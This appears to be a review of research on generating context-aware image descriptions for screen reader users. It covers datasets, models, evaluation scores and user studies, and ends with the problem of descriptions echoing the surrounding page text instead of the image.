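A model needs examples of descriptions together with their pages to learn to write descriptions for a page. The Concadia dataset contains 96,918 images from 41,143 Wikipedia articles, and each image comes with its alt text, caption and the paragraph that follows it in the page's code. Kreiss and colleagues, who built the dataset, left out images whose alt text was only a file name or filler such as "alt text".

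Three types of model were trained to write either descriptions or captions. Two combined an image-recognition network with an LSTM, an older kind of network that writes one word at a time. The third was a larger pretrained model called OSCAR. Some versions received no text. In the LSTM models, a row of ones replaced the missing text to keep the number of adjustable parameters the same as in the versions with context. Other versions received a paragraph from a different image, to test whether any text at all would help.

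The CIDEr scores for one of the LSTM models, multiplied by 100, were:

| Text given with the image | Writing descriptions | Writing captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 |
| A paragraph belonging to another image | 19 | 9 |
| The paragraph that follows the image | 23 | 15 |
| The image's caption (for descriptions) or description (for captions) | 28 | 19 |

In Concadia, real context improved the scores of all three types of model, while an unrelated paragraph slightly lowered them. The gain therefore came from the content of the text, not from having an extra input. This makes Concadia better evidence for the value of context than a comparison between two different systems would be.

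Descriptions, however, gained only two points from the paragraph. A paragraph that comes after an image in the page's code may not discuss it, and the model received no other part of the article. Captions gained five points, which makes sense because their purpose is to connect the image to the article.

The image's caption helped models write descriptions more than the surrounding paragraph did. Since far more Wikipedia images have captions than alt text, developers could use the captions to help generate the missing alt text. But more than 15% of the words in Concadia's descriptions are proper names, and a model that copies a name from the caption can score higher without describing the picture better. A screen reader user would also hear that name twice, once in the caption and once in the description.

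Kreiss and colleagues then tested whether descriptions and captions serve different purposes. They recruited 421 people on Mechanical Turk and analyzed the answers of 277. Each participant saw 32 images, each paired with the original description, the original caption, or a description or caption from the researchers' weakest model. Participants rated how well the text would help someone imagine the picture, and how much they learned from it that they couldn't have learned by looking. Original descriptions scored higher for helping someone imagine the picture, and original captions scored higher for adding information. The model's texts showed the same pattern, although participants more often rejected them as unrelated to the image.

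A developer who trains a model on captions should therefore not expect it to produce good alt text. The experiment didn't compare descriptions written with and without context, so it doesn't show that people preferred the ones written with context.

### Twitter images with their tweets

Tweets are convenient context because they are short and usually about the image posted with them. Srivatsan and colleagues collected 371,270 images from English tweets over 21 days in the summer of 2022, all with alt text written by the people who posted them. In a sample checked by hand, 86% of the alt texts described at least some of what the image showed. News captioning researchers had worked hard to include people's names in their captions, but Srivatsan and colleagues replaced names in the alt text with "person" so that the model wouldn't learn to recognize faces or reveal anyone's identity.

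The model extends ClipCap, an earlier image-only system, and works in four steps:

1. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, turns the image into a list of 512 numbers.
2. A small network converts this list into ten lists of 768 numbers each. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses lists of this size, called embeddings, to represent words and parts of words.
3. The system places these ten lists in front of the embeddings of the tweet.
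4. GPT-2 treats the whole sequence as the beginning of a text and continues it with the alt text.

The language model's design does not need to change, because the model receives the image in the same form as words. Training updates the small network and GPT-2 but leaves CLIP unchanged.

Srivatsan and colleagues compared versions of the system to find out what each input contributed. BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. All scores are multiplied by 100.

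| Input | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (ClipCap trained on the same data) | 1.59 | 0.70 | 8.48 |
| Tweet only | 1.74 | 0.69 | 7.50 |
| Image and a random tweet | 1.17 | 0.55 | 7.91 |
| Image and its own tweet | 7.66 | 1.83 | 8.65 |

The scores are low partly because people write alt text on Twitter in very different ways. The model scored about as well on CIDEr and BLEU-4 with only the tweet as with only the image, and copying the tweet scored worse than either. With both inputs, CIDEr was more than four times as high as with either alone, so the tweet and the image evidently provided different information. When the image was paired with a random tweet, the model sometimes added false details from the tweet.

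The size of this gain is less certain than it appears in the table. ROUGE-L barely changed, and the CIDEr score depended heavily on how the system chose its words. The scores in the table come from a search that keeps the five most promising continuations and blocks repeated three-word phrases. When the researchers allowed repeats, the full model's CIDEr score fell from 7.66 to 1.16. When the model chose the most likely next token each time, it scored 1.45, slightly less than the image-only model in the table. The researchers report that ClipCap was similarly sensitive, so the tweet may still have helped under other settings, but probably not by a factor of four.

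People's judgments showed a smaller benefit. Sighted workers on Mechanical Turk compared alt texts for 954 images and found the full model's text more descriptive in 66.9% of cases and the original ClipCap's in 26.2%, but the original had not been trained on Twitter data. A better measure of what the tweet added is the comparison with a ClipCap trained on the same tweets' images and alt text. There, workers chose the full model's text in only 44.4% of cases and ClipCap's in 37.7%, with the rest tied. The workers could see the tweet, but they were asked which text gave the better literal description, not which one suited the tweet. A text could therefore have lost because it concentrated on the one detail that the tweet was about.

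Some examples do suggest that the tweet influenced the choice of details. For a picture of a bakery, the full model mentioned the donuts, which were relevant to the tweet. But this influence is limited because CLIP processes the image without access to the tweet. If its 512 numbers for the park photograph contain little about the sculpture, GPT-2 would have to leave the sculpture out or guess what it looks like, even when the tweet is about it. Current vision-language models usually give the language model a much more detailed representation of the image, which reduces this problem.

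Srivatsan and colleagues warned that using their system on a real social network would be premature and would probably make things worse for blind and low-vision users. They also noted that the system would be hard to adapt to long articles, where it may be unclear which passage goes with the image.

### Stating the context explicitly

Wikipedia paragraphs and tweets leave the model to work out why the image is there. Droutsas, Spyridonis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging human insight and automation*, state this directly, using a definition of context with five parts:

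- *Image type*, such as a photograph, diagram or icon.
- *Webpage topic*, the subject of the page.
- *Webpage purpose*, such as informing or selling.
- *Image function*, such as decoration, illustration or navigation.
- *Image intent*, what the image is meant to achieve, such as guiding the reader or evoking an emotion.

A template turns these into a short context prompt. One prompt is for a photograph that serves as a button on an informational health page and should evoke an emotion such as compassion.

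The definition covers information that an article's text may not reveal, especially whether an image works as a button. But the topics in the prompts are broad, such as health, travel or education. The encyclopedia articles on gazebos and sculpture could easily get the same prompt for the park photograph, since both are educational pages that use it as an illustration. A model would then need the article's title or text to know which object to describe.

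The training data came from an online game in which players wrote alt text for an image to suit a context prompt, or rated other players' alt text from one to five stars. The 125 participants contributed 1,208 descriptions and 1,836 ratings. The game generated the prompts at random, which is an advantage because a model can't infer the context from the image and has to use the prompt. In Muehlbradt and Kane's study, by contrast, each purpose came with its own kind of photograph.

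Random prompts also produced combinations that no web author would choose. One prompt described a black-and-white photograph of a tree as both a painting and a button on a social media page, used for advertising. It is hard to say what good alt text for that image would be. Players could mention these circumstances, but without a real page they couldn't judge which details of the tree would matter.

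Droutsas and colleagues used the data to train two models. The first uses existing tools to identify objects in the image, write a basic caption and read any lettering. T5-Small, a small language model, then writes alt text from this information and the context prompt. Seventeen former players rated its output for 20 combinations of image and context, alongside output from the same model without the training. The trained model received the higher rating in 168 comparisons and the untrained one in 92, with 80 ties.

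Both versions of the model received the context prompt when they wrote alt text, but only one had trained on the players' alt text and ratings. The paper's abstract describes the other as "trained without contextual inputs". The result shows that training on the players' data helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of context. The largest improvement was from "Person, tree, sky" to a sentence about a young woman holding a slice of watermelon in front of her face. That sentence is much better alt text on almost any page, and the model could have learned to write such sentences from examples without context.

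The test may also have been too easy. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the data and then used it to write alt text for the whole dataset. Their criteria for choosing the 20 test combinations did not exclude the ones the model had trained on.

### Sorting out decorative images

The same system tries to identify decorative images before it writes any descriptions. This is the first decision in the University of Minnesota Duluth's decision tree, and it depends on the page as well as the image. Players of the game could mark an image as decorative in the context they were given, and a classifier based on BERT, a Google language model, learned from their choices.

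Of the images the classifier marked as decorative, 84% were decorative according to the players (precision), and it found 78% of the images the players had marked as decorative (recall). These figures are probably too high, because Droutsas and colleagues excluded cases on which players disagreed and didn't use an independent set of test images. Players had marked six of the 20 test combinations as decorative, but the trained system identified only two of them and wrote descriptions for the other four.

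If the system describes a decorative image, listeners hear a sentence they don't need, but if it marks an informative image as decorative, they lose the content. The trained version made the second error with a graph of the number of students in each class. It described the graph only as a photo marked as "Eye Candy", the game's term for decorative images, and its text had an average rating of 1.59. The untrained version's text, which at least identified what the graph was about, averaged 3.00.

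That message would be unsuitable even for an image that really was decorative, which should have an empty alt attribute, because it interrupts the listener without telling them anything useful. A website could easily leave the attribute empty whenever the classifier marks an image as decorative, but if the classifier mislabeled a graph, the listener would have no sign that it was missing.

### Training with and without context prompts

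The second model comes closer to testing the effect of context. Droutsas and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that takes the image directly as input. They trained it with direct preference optimization, using pairs of alt texts for the same image and context, one rated higher than the other. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-rated text and less likely to write the other.

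One version had the context prompts during training and the other did not. Everything else was the same, and both versions received the prompts when they wrote alt text for the test. The first author scored 399 texts from each version, giving one point for each of the five parts of the definition that a text included. The version trained with prompts averaged 3.22 points, compared with 1.64 for the version trained without them, and 317 of its texts scored at least three points, compared with 60.

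This is good evidence that training a model with the prompts makes it put more of their content into its alt text, although only one person did the scoring. Nobody rated these texts for quality, so it is not evidence that the alt text was better. Droutsas and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.467 between context presence and ratings, but that was for alt text written by players, who had been asked to write for the prompt. A model can score higher by repeating the prompt, as some of the outputs do.

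The score can also miss a good use of context. In the sculpture article, "A bronze figure on a pedestal, with a gazebo behind it" would put the right object first. But it would earn few points or none, because it doesn't mention the type of page, its purpose or the reason for the image. Adding that the photograph illustrates an educational webpage would raise the score but tell a listener nothing new, since they are already on that page.

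The study also did not test the original Qwen model, which could already follow instructions about context. The gap between the two versions may exist because training with prompts improved this ability, because training without them weakened it, or both. No screen reader users took part in either evaluation, so it is unknown whether they would prefer the texts with more context.

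## Building a description from a live web page

In the game that Droutsas and colleagues used to collect training data, each image came with a short statement of its context. A live web page has no such statement, so software has to find the passage that explains an image among menus, advertisements and links to other articles. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel built a Chrome extension that tries to do this whenever a user selects an image. It relies on GPT-4V, an OpenAI vision-language model from 2023. They compared the extension's descriptions with context-free ones, first in a technical test and then in a study with 12 blind and low-vision people.

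### From the page to the description

After the user clicks an image, the extension goes through nine steps:

1. It collects the page's title and address, the image's existing alt text, and the text of headings, paragraphs and links.
2. It scores each passage by its position on the page and its similarity to the image, and drops passages with almost no similarity.
3. It sends the page's address to GPT-4, which returns the site's name, a category such as news or dating, and a short statement of the site's purpose. For people.com, the purpose was "celebrity news and entertainment content".
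4. GPT-4V receives the image and this purpose, and writes a first description of whatever is in focus.
5. GPT-4V picks out words from the first description, the alt text, the title and the passages, and pairs each with something in the image. It might pair "Rose Garden" with the flowers in the background. Further prompts merge duplicates and discard words that match nothing visible.
6. GPT-4V replaces people's names with letters.
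7. GPT-4V writes a long description from the image and the remaining words, giving priority to words from high-scoring passages.
8. GPT-4V puts the names back. Because it sometimes ignores them, the extension runs this step three times, and GPT-4V chooses the version with the most visual details and names and the greatest objectivity.
9. GPT-4V shortens the chosen version.

This takes 30 seconds to a minute. The short description then appears in a separate window, and the user can expand it to get the long one. The window also includes GPT-4V's context-free descriptions, so users can compare them with the context-aware ones and perhaps notice an error.

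One test image was a photograph of the Obama family on people.com. The short context-free description begins "A family of four poses outdoors, smiling at the camera." The context-aware one names all four people, describes each person's clothing and mentions the White House behind them. An earlier draft referred to Malia Obama as "M", because GPT-4V normally will not identify people in photographs. With letters, it can describe each person, and the extension can add only names that the page already gives. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel found no people misnamed in their tests, but they warn that this could happen with large groups. The Obama photograph was an easy case, since its alt text already identified which daughter was on the left and which on the right.

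The fifth step exists because an earlier version, which gave GPT-4V the page's code or text directly, tended to repeat the page instead of describing the image. The filter tests grounding, which is how well the image supports a statement. GPT-4V runs this test itself, so if it detects something that isn't in the image, it may also keep the word for it.

The third step gives only a rough idea of purpose. Like Droutsas and colleagues' context prompts, it would probably not distinguish the article on gazebos from the one on sculpture, so the extension must use the page's title and text to tell them apart. The extension also doesn't check whether an image is decorative. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel assume that someone who clicks an image wants to know what is in it, which is reasonable for a tool that works on request but not for one that fills in alt text across a whole site.

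### Scoring the text around an image

The score for each passage is

score = 0.55 × proximity + 0.10 × layout + 0.35 × similarity

- *Proximity* is the distance from the center of the image to the nearest edge of the passage, divided by the distance to the farthest passage on the page.
- *Layout* is 0.9 for a passage to the left or right of the image and 0.8 for one above or below it. Text at the side is less common, but on shopping pages it often gives details of the product.
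- *Similarity* measures how well the words match the picture, according to CLIP.

The formula as printed favors distant text, because it defines proximity as 0 for a passage right beside the image's center and 1 for the farthest passage. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel clearly mean to favor nearby text, and their software may subtract the distance from 1, but they don't say so. The paper's one sample score, 0.532 for a passage that names Barack Obama, is consistent with either reading.

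Suppose the park photograph appears in an article about sculpture, and the page also contains the three invented passages below. For the sentence about the bronze figure, the printed formula gives

0.55 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.555

| Passage | Distance | Layout | Similarity | Score as printed | Score if nearer text ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Print this article", just below the photograph | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.178 | 0.673 |
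| "The bronze figure stands on a granite pedestal", to the right | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.555 | 0.665 |
| "More from our archive", at the bottom of the page | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.150 |

On either reading, the only useful sentence ranks below a piece of standard page text. If nearer text ranks higher, the print link ranks narrowly first because it is so close, although the sentence is far more similar to the picture. If the formula works as printed, the archive link ranks first because it is so far away. Layout hardly affects the ranking, because the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 changes the score by only 0.01. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel intended layout mainly to break ties.

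In this example, the wrong ranking would probably do little harm, because neither link names anything visible and the fifth step would discard both. It would do more harm if the highest-scoring passage named something visible but unimportant, such as the gazebo. GPT-4V would then be instructed to prioritize the gazebo in an article about sculpture. The extension also takes people's names from the highest-scoring passage, so a caption for a neighboring photograph could supply the wrong name.

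Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel chose the weights by trying them out during early testing. They leave measuring how much each part of the system contributes to later research. A current model could probably combine several of the nine steps, but it would still have to identify which text on a crowded page belongs with the image.

### Accuracy with and without the page

The technical test used 24 images, each from a different website. The sites were six shops, six news sites, six social media pages and six blogs. The pages averaged 1,620 words. GPT-4V described each image from the image alone, from the image with the page's full HTML, and through the extension's nine steps. Each method produced a long and a short version, for a total of 144 descriptions and 708 sentences.

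Two researchers judged the sentences without knowing which method had produced them. A sentence counted as inaccurate if it contained even one error, such as a hat that was not in the picture. It counted as subjective if it included an opinion without visual evidence, and as irrelevant if it included a detail that didn't matter on that page, such as the color of a floor lamp on a site selling dresses. On a sample that both judged, their agreement ranged from moderate to substantial.

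In their results, Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel report that all three methods produced similar shares of accurate, objective and relevant sentences. In their discussion, however, they write that the context-aware descriptions had fewer false details and subjective statements than the context-free ones. There may have been a small difference in that direction, but with 24 images it is safer to conclude only that adding context from the page didn't make the descriptions noticeably less accurate.

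All the methods made errors that fitted the scene, such as a small dog in a garden or a factory beside a parking lot full of new cars. The page context sometimes caused another kind of error. One post about the transformation of the singer Billie Eilish's brand included a photograph of her with her Grammy awards. The context-aware description said that the gleam of the awards symbolized "both a brand transformation and her rise as a global phenomenon", which nothing in the photograph shows.

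The context-free descriptions did about as well on relevance, which is surprising because the main reason to use the page is to choose relevant details. This may be partly because the researchers checked each sentence for irrelevant details, which doesn't measure whether the description put the most important object first or left it out. The clearest measurable effect of the page was on names. The extension's descriptions contained more names of people and places than those from the other methods, especially on news sites and social media, but few on shopping sites, where such names seldom matter.

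### What 12 readers preferred

All 12 participants used screen readers and had experience with AI image descriptions. Seven were totally blind and five had some light perception. For each of six images from the technical test, they browsed the web page for two minutes, then rated a context-free and a context-aware description on five-point scales, without knowing which was which. The order varied. Participants heard the short version of each and could ask for the long one, but rarely did.

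They preferred the context-aware description 76% of the time, or in about 55 of 72 comparisons. Its average ratings were also higher on all four questions:

| Question | Context-free | Context-aware | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.48 | 4.13 | 0.65 |
| Imaginability | 3.33 | 4.08 | 0.75 |
| Relevance | 3.79 | 4.09 | 0.30 |
| Plausibility (trust that it is correct) | 3.27 | 3.75 | 0.48 |

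Length is unlikely to explain the preference. Across the 24 images in the technical test, the short descriptions averaged 56 words without context and 57 with it, and the long descriptions were about a quarter shorter with context than without.

Relevance improved the least, perhaps because the question asked how well the description captured "the relevant aspects of the image", not what was relevant to the page. Imaginability improved the most, and participants' comments suggest that names and specific terms contributed a lot to this. All 12 found terms from the page useful, such as "Himalayas" instead of "mountain range". One said he felt immersed when he heard people's names, whereas "a man" and "woman" had made him stop and process the sentence again.

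The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the page, though. The context-free description came from a one-line prompt plus a request to shorten the result. The context-aware one came from a long series of prompts that checked details against the image and chose the best of three versions. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra steps. A fairer test would have repeated them without any text from the page. The statistical tests also seem to treat all 72 pairs of ratings as independent, although they came from only 12 people and six images. The reported significance levels therefore probably overstate how certain the results are.

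In a second task, each participant chose an image from each of two websites. They preferred the context-aware description for 16 of these 24 images and the context-free one for five, and had no clear preference for the other three. These images are closer to what people meet in their own browsing, but this time the descriptions were labeled, so participants who liked the idea of using context may have favored the context-aware ones. One participant, who worked in the car industry, chose a photograph of two red cars on a car website. The context-free description identified a Mercedes-Benz and a BMW. He thought the context-aware one was far better because it gave the models, a Mercedes-AMG C 43 and a BMW M340i.

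### The sofa

The emphasis changed most clearly for a photograph from a furniture shop. It showed a sofa in a furnished room, much like the invented photograph that an image-only model would usually describe as a room. The context-free description began with the room, then mentioned a large sofa in "velvet-like fabric", a vase of flowers, sheer curtains, a patterned rug, a coffee table with books, matching lamps and a framed picture. The context-aware description began with the sofa and covered its wooden frame, striped cushions, tufted back and chenille-textured fabric.

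Ten of the 12 participants preferred the context-aware version. One said it had "focused on the sofa, that was what the image was about", and that she didn't care about the light, the table or the rug. The other two preferred the context-free version because knowing about the room could help them decide what to buy. One of them liked learning how the sofa went with a table and how it might match other furniture.

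These two participants saw the same page as the other ten and presumably had the same general purpose, so neither the page nor the purpose of buying a sofa fully determines what a description should include. A good description for this page might mostly describe the sofa, then add a sentence about its size and the furniture around it. The extension's steps allow this, but their instructions concentrate on the elements in focus.

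Some of the sofa's details also came from the seller. The product's name includes the word "chenille", which is more specific than "velvet-like" and probably correct. The description also called the frame solid wood, which a photograph can hardly confirm because it doesn't show what is under the surface. The phrase passed the filter because GPT-4V could match it to a visible frame. A buyer might still want to know what the frame is made of, but the description should attribute that detail to the shop.

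### Unfamiliar terms and missing details

Specific terms help only listeners who know what they mean. In the short context-aware description, Billie Eilish was holding "multiple golden Grammy trophies". Two participants didn't know what a Grammy looks like and wanted to combine this description with the context-free version, which called them gold gramophone trophies. A sighted reader who doesn't know the award can see its shape in the photograph, but a blind listener who hears only its name doesn't learn what it looks like.

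The long context-aware description explained that the trophies were shaped like gramophones, but this was of little use to people who rarely opened the long version. The short description could have given both the name and the shape by saying "gramophone-shaped Grammy trophies." Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel instead suggest letting users select an unfamiliar term to hear what the thing looks like in the image.

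How useful a detail is also depends on the reader. A description of a dress mentioned its thin straps and asymmetrical hem. One participant said these details gave her a mental picture. Another didn't know what the terms meant, but thought they would suit someone who had shopped for dresses. The researchers had chosen the page for him, and he might never have visited it otherwise. The images participants chose themselves are better evidence of how often a page's vocabulary suits its readers.

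A description can also omit the detail that the page draws attention to. One news article was about a "protective" gesture that Prince Harry made toward Meghan Markle. The short context-aware description included their names, his watch, red hair and beard, and the neckline and sleeves of her dress, but not the gesture. The context-free description mentioned that they were walking side by side with serious expressions, and two participants found it easier to imagine. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel treat this as a loss of useful subjective detail. It is also a failure to use the context, because the photograph was there to show the gesture in the headline. The extension chooses among three versions based on names and the number of visual details, without checking whether the description covers the point of the article.

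The extension works less well when a page has little text, such as a photographer's portfolio, or when the text has little to do with the picture, such as a stock photograph on a page about a company's services. It also has the same difficulties with diagrams as the model it uses.

### Labeling a button by the screen it opens

The current page may not contain enough information to describe an image that works as a link or button. W3C advises saying where a link goes or what a button does, which may become clear only after someone presses it. In mobile apps, the text a screen reader announces for such a button is called a content label.

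*Early Accessibility* (2025) presents AltIcon, a tool that suggests icon labels to app developers using only the current screen. It gives a model the details of the icon and of the elements around it in the app's code, and asks it to describe the icon's function in two to seven words. This works if the surrounding elements reveal the function, but a sparse screen may not offer enough clues to label a generic symbol.

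*Caption* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and Nie, 2025) also uses the screen that a button opens. The system presses the button automatically, waits for a set time and captures the new screen. A model first summarizes that screen, with instructions to ignore navigation features such as back buttons and to describe changing content in general terms. The label for a button that opens a news feed, for example, shouldn't come from that day's top story. The model then writes the label from the button, the original screen and the new screen.

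The team tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 480 image buttons from three collections of Android screens. They used 78 buttons to compare presenting the destination as a screenshot, a written summary or both, and detected no difference. Seven raters compared pairs of labels for the other 402 buttons. The raters preferred Caption's labels 52.2% of the time and labels that people had written for an earlier dataset 25.7% of the time. In comparisons with a model that used only the current screen, they preferred Caption's labels 39.5% of the time and the other model's 34.3% of the time. They favored neither label in the remaining comparisons.

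The second comparison is the better test of next-screen context, and the advantage there is small but statistically significant. Many buttons probably have an obvious function, so the next screen would help only with the others. Zhong and colleagues give examples of generic symbols and buttons whose appearance suggests the wrong action. They call the results preliminary and say future tests should include regular screen reader users.

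The tests used recordings of screens. A live version would face an added difficulty, because software can't safely press a button to find out what it does if the button might place an order or delete a message.

### Other page-aware tools

Several other tools give text from the page to a model, in different ways. *SmartCaption AI* (2024) describes a Chrome extension that summarizes the page and gives the summary to a language model along with the image. The extension then inserts the description into the page for a screen reader to speak. Its descriptions scored an average of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 3.6 and 1.7 for two existing tools. The comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the summary contributed. A summary of a long page keeps the main topic but may omit the one sentence that discusses the picture.

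Alt Mate, a student project described in *Final Project Handin*, uses the raw HTML around each image. This is simpler than scoring passages and keeps nearby text, but similar input led GPT-4V to repeat the page's content in Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's early trials.

A tool can also use the page's context too late. *Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation* (2026) presents a system that repairs websites automatically. It downloads each image that lacks alt text and has GPT-4o write a concise description. It then puts the descriptions into a larger prompt that covers the whole page and includes screenshots at phone, tablet and desktop sizes. The model that repairs the page could shorten an unsuitable description or perhaps leave it out. But if GPT-4o had described only the gazebo in the park photograph, that model could describe the sculpture only from what was visible in the screenshots.

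Some tools use context for tasks other than describing an image on the page. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that answers questions about a user's own image with evidence from the page. In one example, a user with a picture of a tiger asks whether it is the same species as the tiger in the article. *Coral* (2026) presents an extension that describes changes in a web interface to blind and low-vision people. It combines the current page with the user's recent actions and earlier states of the page, then sends a short message to the user's screen reader. The history matters because the same new panel might appear because the user pressed a button or as an unexpected interruption.

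### What browsers and screen readers send to a model

Research prototypes are ahead of the description features in widely used browsers and screen readers, at least according to the makers' documentation. Chrome can describe images that have no alt text. Google's *Get image descriptions on Chrome* says the browser sends the images to Google's servers, but doesn't mention sending the surrounding text. Google's *Using AI to give people who are blind the “full picture”* acknowledges that these descriptions aren't as good as those by "a human who can include additional context".

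Narrator, the screen reader built into Windows, describes the image or control that the user has selected, including charts and unlabeled buttons. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions*, updated in June 2025, the models use "contextual cues in the entire image", such as the number on an athlete's jersey. These cues come from the picture, not from the page around it. Microsoft's sample description, of seedlings in small black containers, adds that their arrangement "may symbolize growth". A page selling seed trays would probably not need that interpretation.

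The Windows screen reader JAWS has separate features for images and pages. Freedom Scientific's *New and Improved Features in JAWS* covers a Picture Smart command that describes the selected picture or control. The company's *New Features of JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion 2026* (2025) introduces Page Explorer, which uses AI to summarize a web page. A June 2026 training session, *Use AI Features in JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion*, presents these as different tools, alongside a third for labeling buttons. JAWS users can get a summary of an article and a description of its photograph, but may have to connect the two themselves.

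NVDA's developers tried a model that runs on the user's computer. *NVDA 64-bit with on-device image description alpha build now available* announced a test version that needed a download of about 230 megabytes and sent nothing to the internet. The model often described things that weren't there, especially in images other than photographs. In *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*, the developers responded by putting "Could be" before every description and warning users not to rely on the feature in high-stakes situations. In February, Shah (2026) asked in *Status of AI-powered image description feature* what had happened to the feature, and another member of the mailing list replied that the developers had removed it from the test version for now because of quality problems.

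NVDA users can also use add-ons such as *Vision Assistant Pro*, which uses Google's Gemini. In the June 2026 forum discussion of the add-on, one user explains that he has it read the whole screen and then types a request such as "describe the image after the third heading." The model has the visible text as well as the picture, but the user must know roughly where the image is and wait for the screen to be read first. Uhallo's *Nvision*, a Chrome extension whose store page showed six users, is advertised as providing "context-aware" descriptions for blind and low-vision people, though that label alone doesn't show which parts of a page it uses.

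Sending the page along with the image also reduces privacy. The address and text of a public news article reveal little, but the text around a picture in a family album or a private message may be more sensitive than the picture. Participants in Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's study were already uneasy about sending images to an outside server, and often said they would prefer a model on their own device. Such a model would need to handle a page's text as well as its images, and NVDA's small model proved too unreliable at an easier task.

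## Descriptions that repeat the page instead of describing the image

A model that receives a web page along with an image can write a fluent, relevant description without using the image. In early trials of their extension, Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel gave GPT-4V a news article and its image, and the model summarized the article. In *echoing*, the description takes its content from the surrounding text instead of the image. This is the main risk of giving a model the page, and a blind listener may find it hard to notice because the description fits the page very well.

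### What echoing looks like

An echo is easiest to recognize when it summarizes the page. Suppose a model receives the park photograph with the article on sculpture and writes "Sculptors have cast figures in bronze since ancient times." This sentence doesn't describe a picture, so a listener can at least tell that something went wrong.

A model can also copy the label for the type of page into its description. In the study by Droutsas and colleagues, the context prompt for a photograph of a woman on a ledge described a social media page meant to sell something. The trained model placed her "on a ledge in front of a social media page", as if the page were part of the scene. Raters gave this description an average of 2.06 out of five, compared with 3.12 for the untrained model's "Woman standing on a ledge with her head tilted". They also preferred the untrained model's "Coffee beans and a coffee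 pot" (3.82) to "A photo of coffee beans showing how to make your own coffee" (2.94).

Raters didn't always object to leaked labels. The trained model's text for a photograph of a blonde woman ended with "Button Operation", because the prompt presented the image as a button. That text averaged 3.40, while a player's text for the same image and prompt had averaged 2.20 in the game. The model may have learned the phrase from players, at least one of whom ended an alt text the same way. The phrase concerns the image's function, which matters for a button, but screen readers normally announce that a control is a button.

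Sometimes a description adopts the page's interpretation of the image. The post that accompanied the photograph of Billie Eilish with her Grammys included the sentence "With a brand transformation, Billie Eilish became a global phenomenon." The context-aware description then explained the gleam of the trophies as a symbol of her brand transformation and her status as a global phenomenon. GPT-4V also interpreted the photograph without the page, writing that it conveyed "a sense of accomplishment and pride", so the page supplied the publicist's message but wasn't the reason the model interpreted the image.

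Repeating the page does the most harm when the description asserts something the image doesn't show. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel give the hypothetical example of a vacation rental listing that falsely mentions a basketball hoop, which a model then adds to its description of the photograph. Similarly, if an article reports that a mayor opened a library and the photograph shows only the building, a model might write that the mayor is standing at the door, which sounds just like an accurate visual description.

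### Borrowing a word from the page

A description can use the page's words without merely echoing the page. When the extension wrote "Himalayas" instead of "mountain range", it used the page to name mountains that were visible in the photograph. One test is to replace the borrowed word with a plain one and check whether the image supports the result. "Snow on the Himalayas" becomes "snow on mountains", which someone can compare with the photograph. Without the brand transformation, the sentence about Eilish describes only some shiny trophies. No plainer word for the basketball hoop would match anything in the picture.

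This check doesn't show that a name borrowed from the page is correct. A photograph of snowy peaks may not show whether they are in the Himalayas or the Andes, and a travel site may have used the wrong stock photograph. The description would then repeat the site's mistake, even if it described the snow accurately. Borrowing a name is safest when the page clearly connects it with that image, as a caption does. Even then, a listener who has just heard the caption gains little from hearing the name again without any visual detail.

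### Copies in the training data

Models can learn to repeat the page's text from people and websites that do it. In the English part of WIT, a large dataset of Wikipedia images and their accompanying text, 65% of the alt texts are identical to the caption. A model trained to produce these alt texts with the caption as input could get 65% of them exactly right by copying, so training would reinforce copying and do little to teach the model to use the image.

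Developers can remove alt text that exactly copies the text around it. Srivatsan and colleagues did so for the Twitter dataset, because some people paste their tweet into the alt text field. Paraphrases are harder to remove, since good alt text also shares words with the surrounding text.

Some training examples deliberately put article text where an image description should be. *KORE* (2025), a method for teaching models new facts, includes questions about news images with answers in the form "The image depicts {title}. {summary}". The summary condenses the facts into at most 25 words. This is a sensible way to teach a model about recent events, but it also teaches the model to continue "The image depicts" with information that nobody could get from looking at the image.

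Scoring can also encourage echoing. Droutsas and colleagues gave descriptions up to five points for context details. One description repeated the context label, placing a drawing of an airplane "on a health website button designed to inform and evoke compassion", and received all five points. The version trained without context prompts described a simple line drawing of an airplane in flight, with dashed lines suggesting speed, and received none.

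To test how well copying alone works, Srivatsan and colleagues scored the unchanged tweet as if it were alt text. The table compares its scores with those of their own model and of BLIP-2, a captioning model that saw only the image and was not trained on Twitter data. METEOR is another measure of the words two texts share, and all scores are multiplied by 100.

| Method | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
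|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet copied unchanged | 0.23 | 2.07 | 4.80 | 0.45 |
| BLIP-2, image only | 0.11 | 1.45 | 6.74 | 1.38 |
| Full model, image and tweet | 1.83 | 3.07 | 8.65 | 7.66 |
| Full model, reranked by similarity to the tweet | 1.90 | 3.26 | 8.82 | 6.79 |

The full model did much better than copying the tweet on all four scores, so it was doing more than repeating the text. But copying beat BLIP-2 on two of the scores, even though a copied tweet contains nothing from the image and the researchers had already removed the alt texts that copying would have matched best.

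For the last row, the model produced five candidate alt texts, and the system chose the one most similar to the tweet according to ROUGE-L. Srivatsan and colleagues reasoned that a tweet often mentions the most relevant things in its image, so good alt text should share words with it. This reranking raised three scores slightly and lowered CIDEr. With the image-only ClipCap model, it raised METEOR and ROUGE-L but lowered the other two scores.

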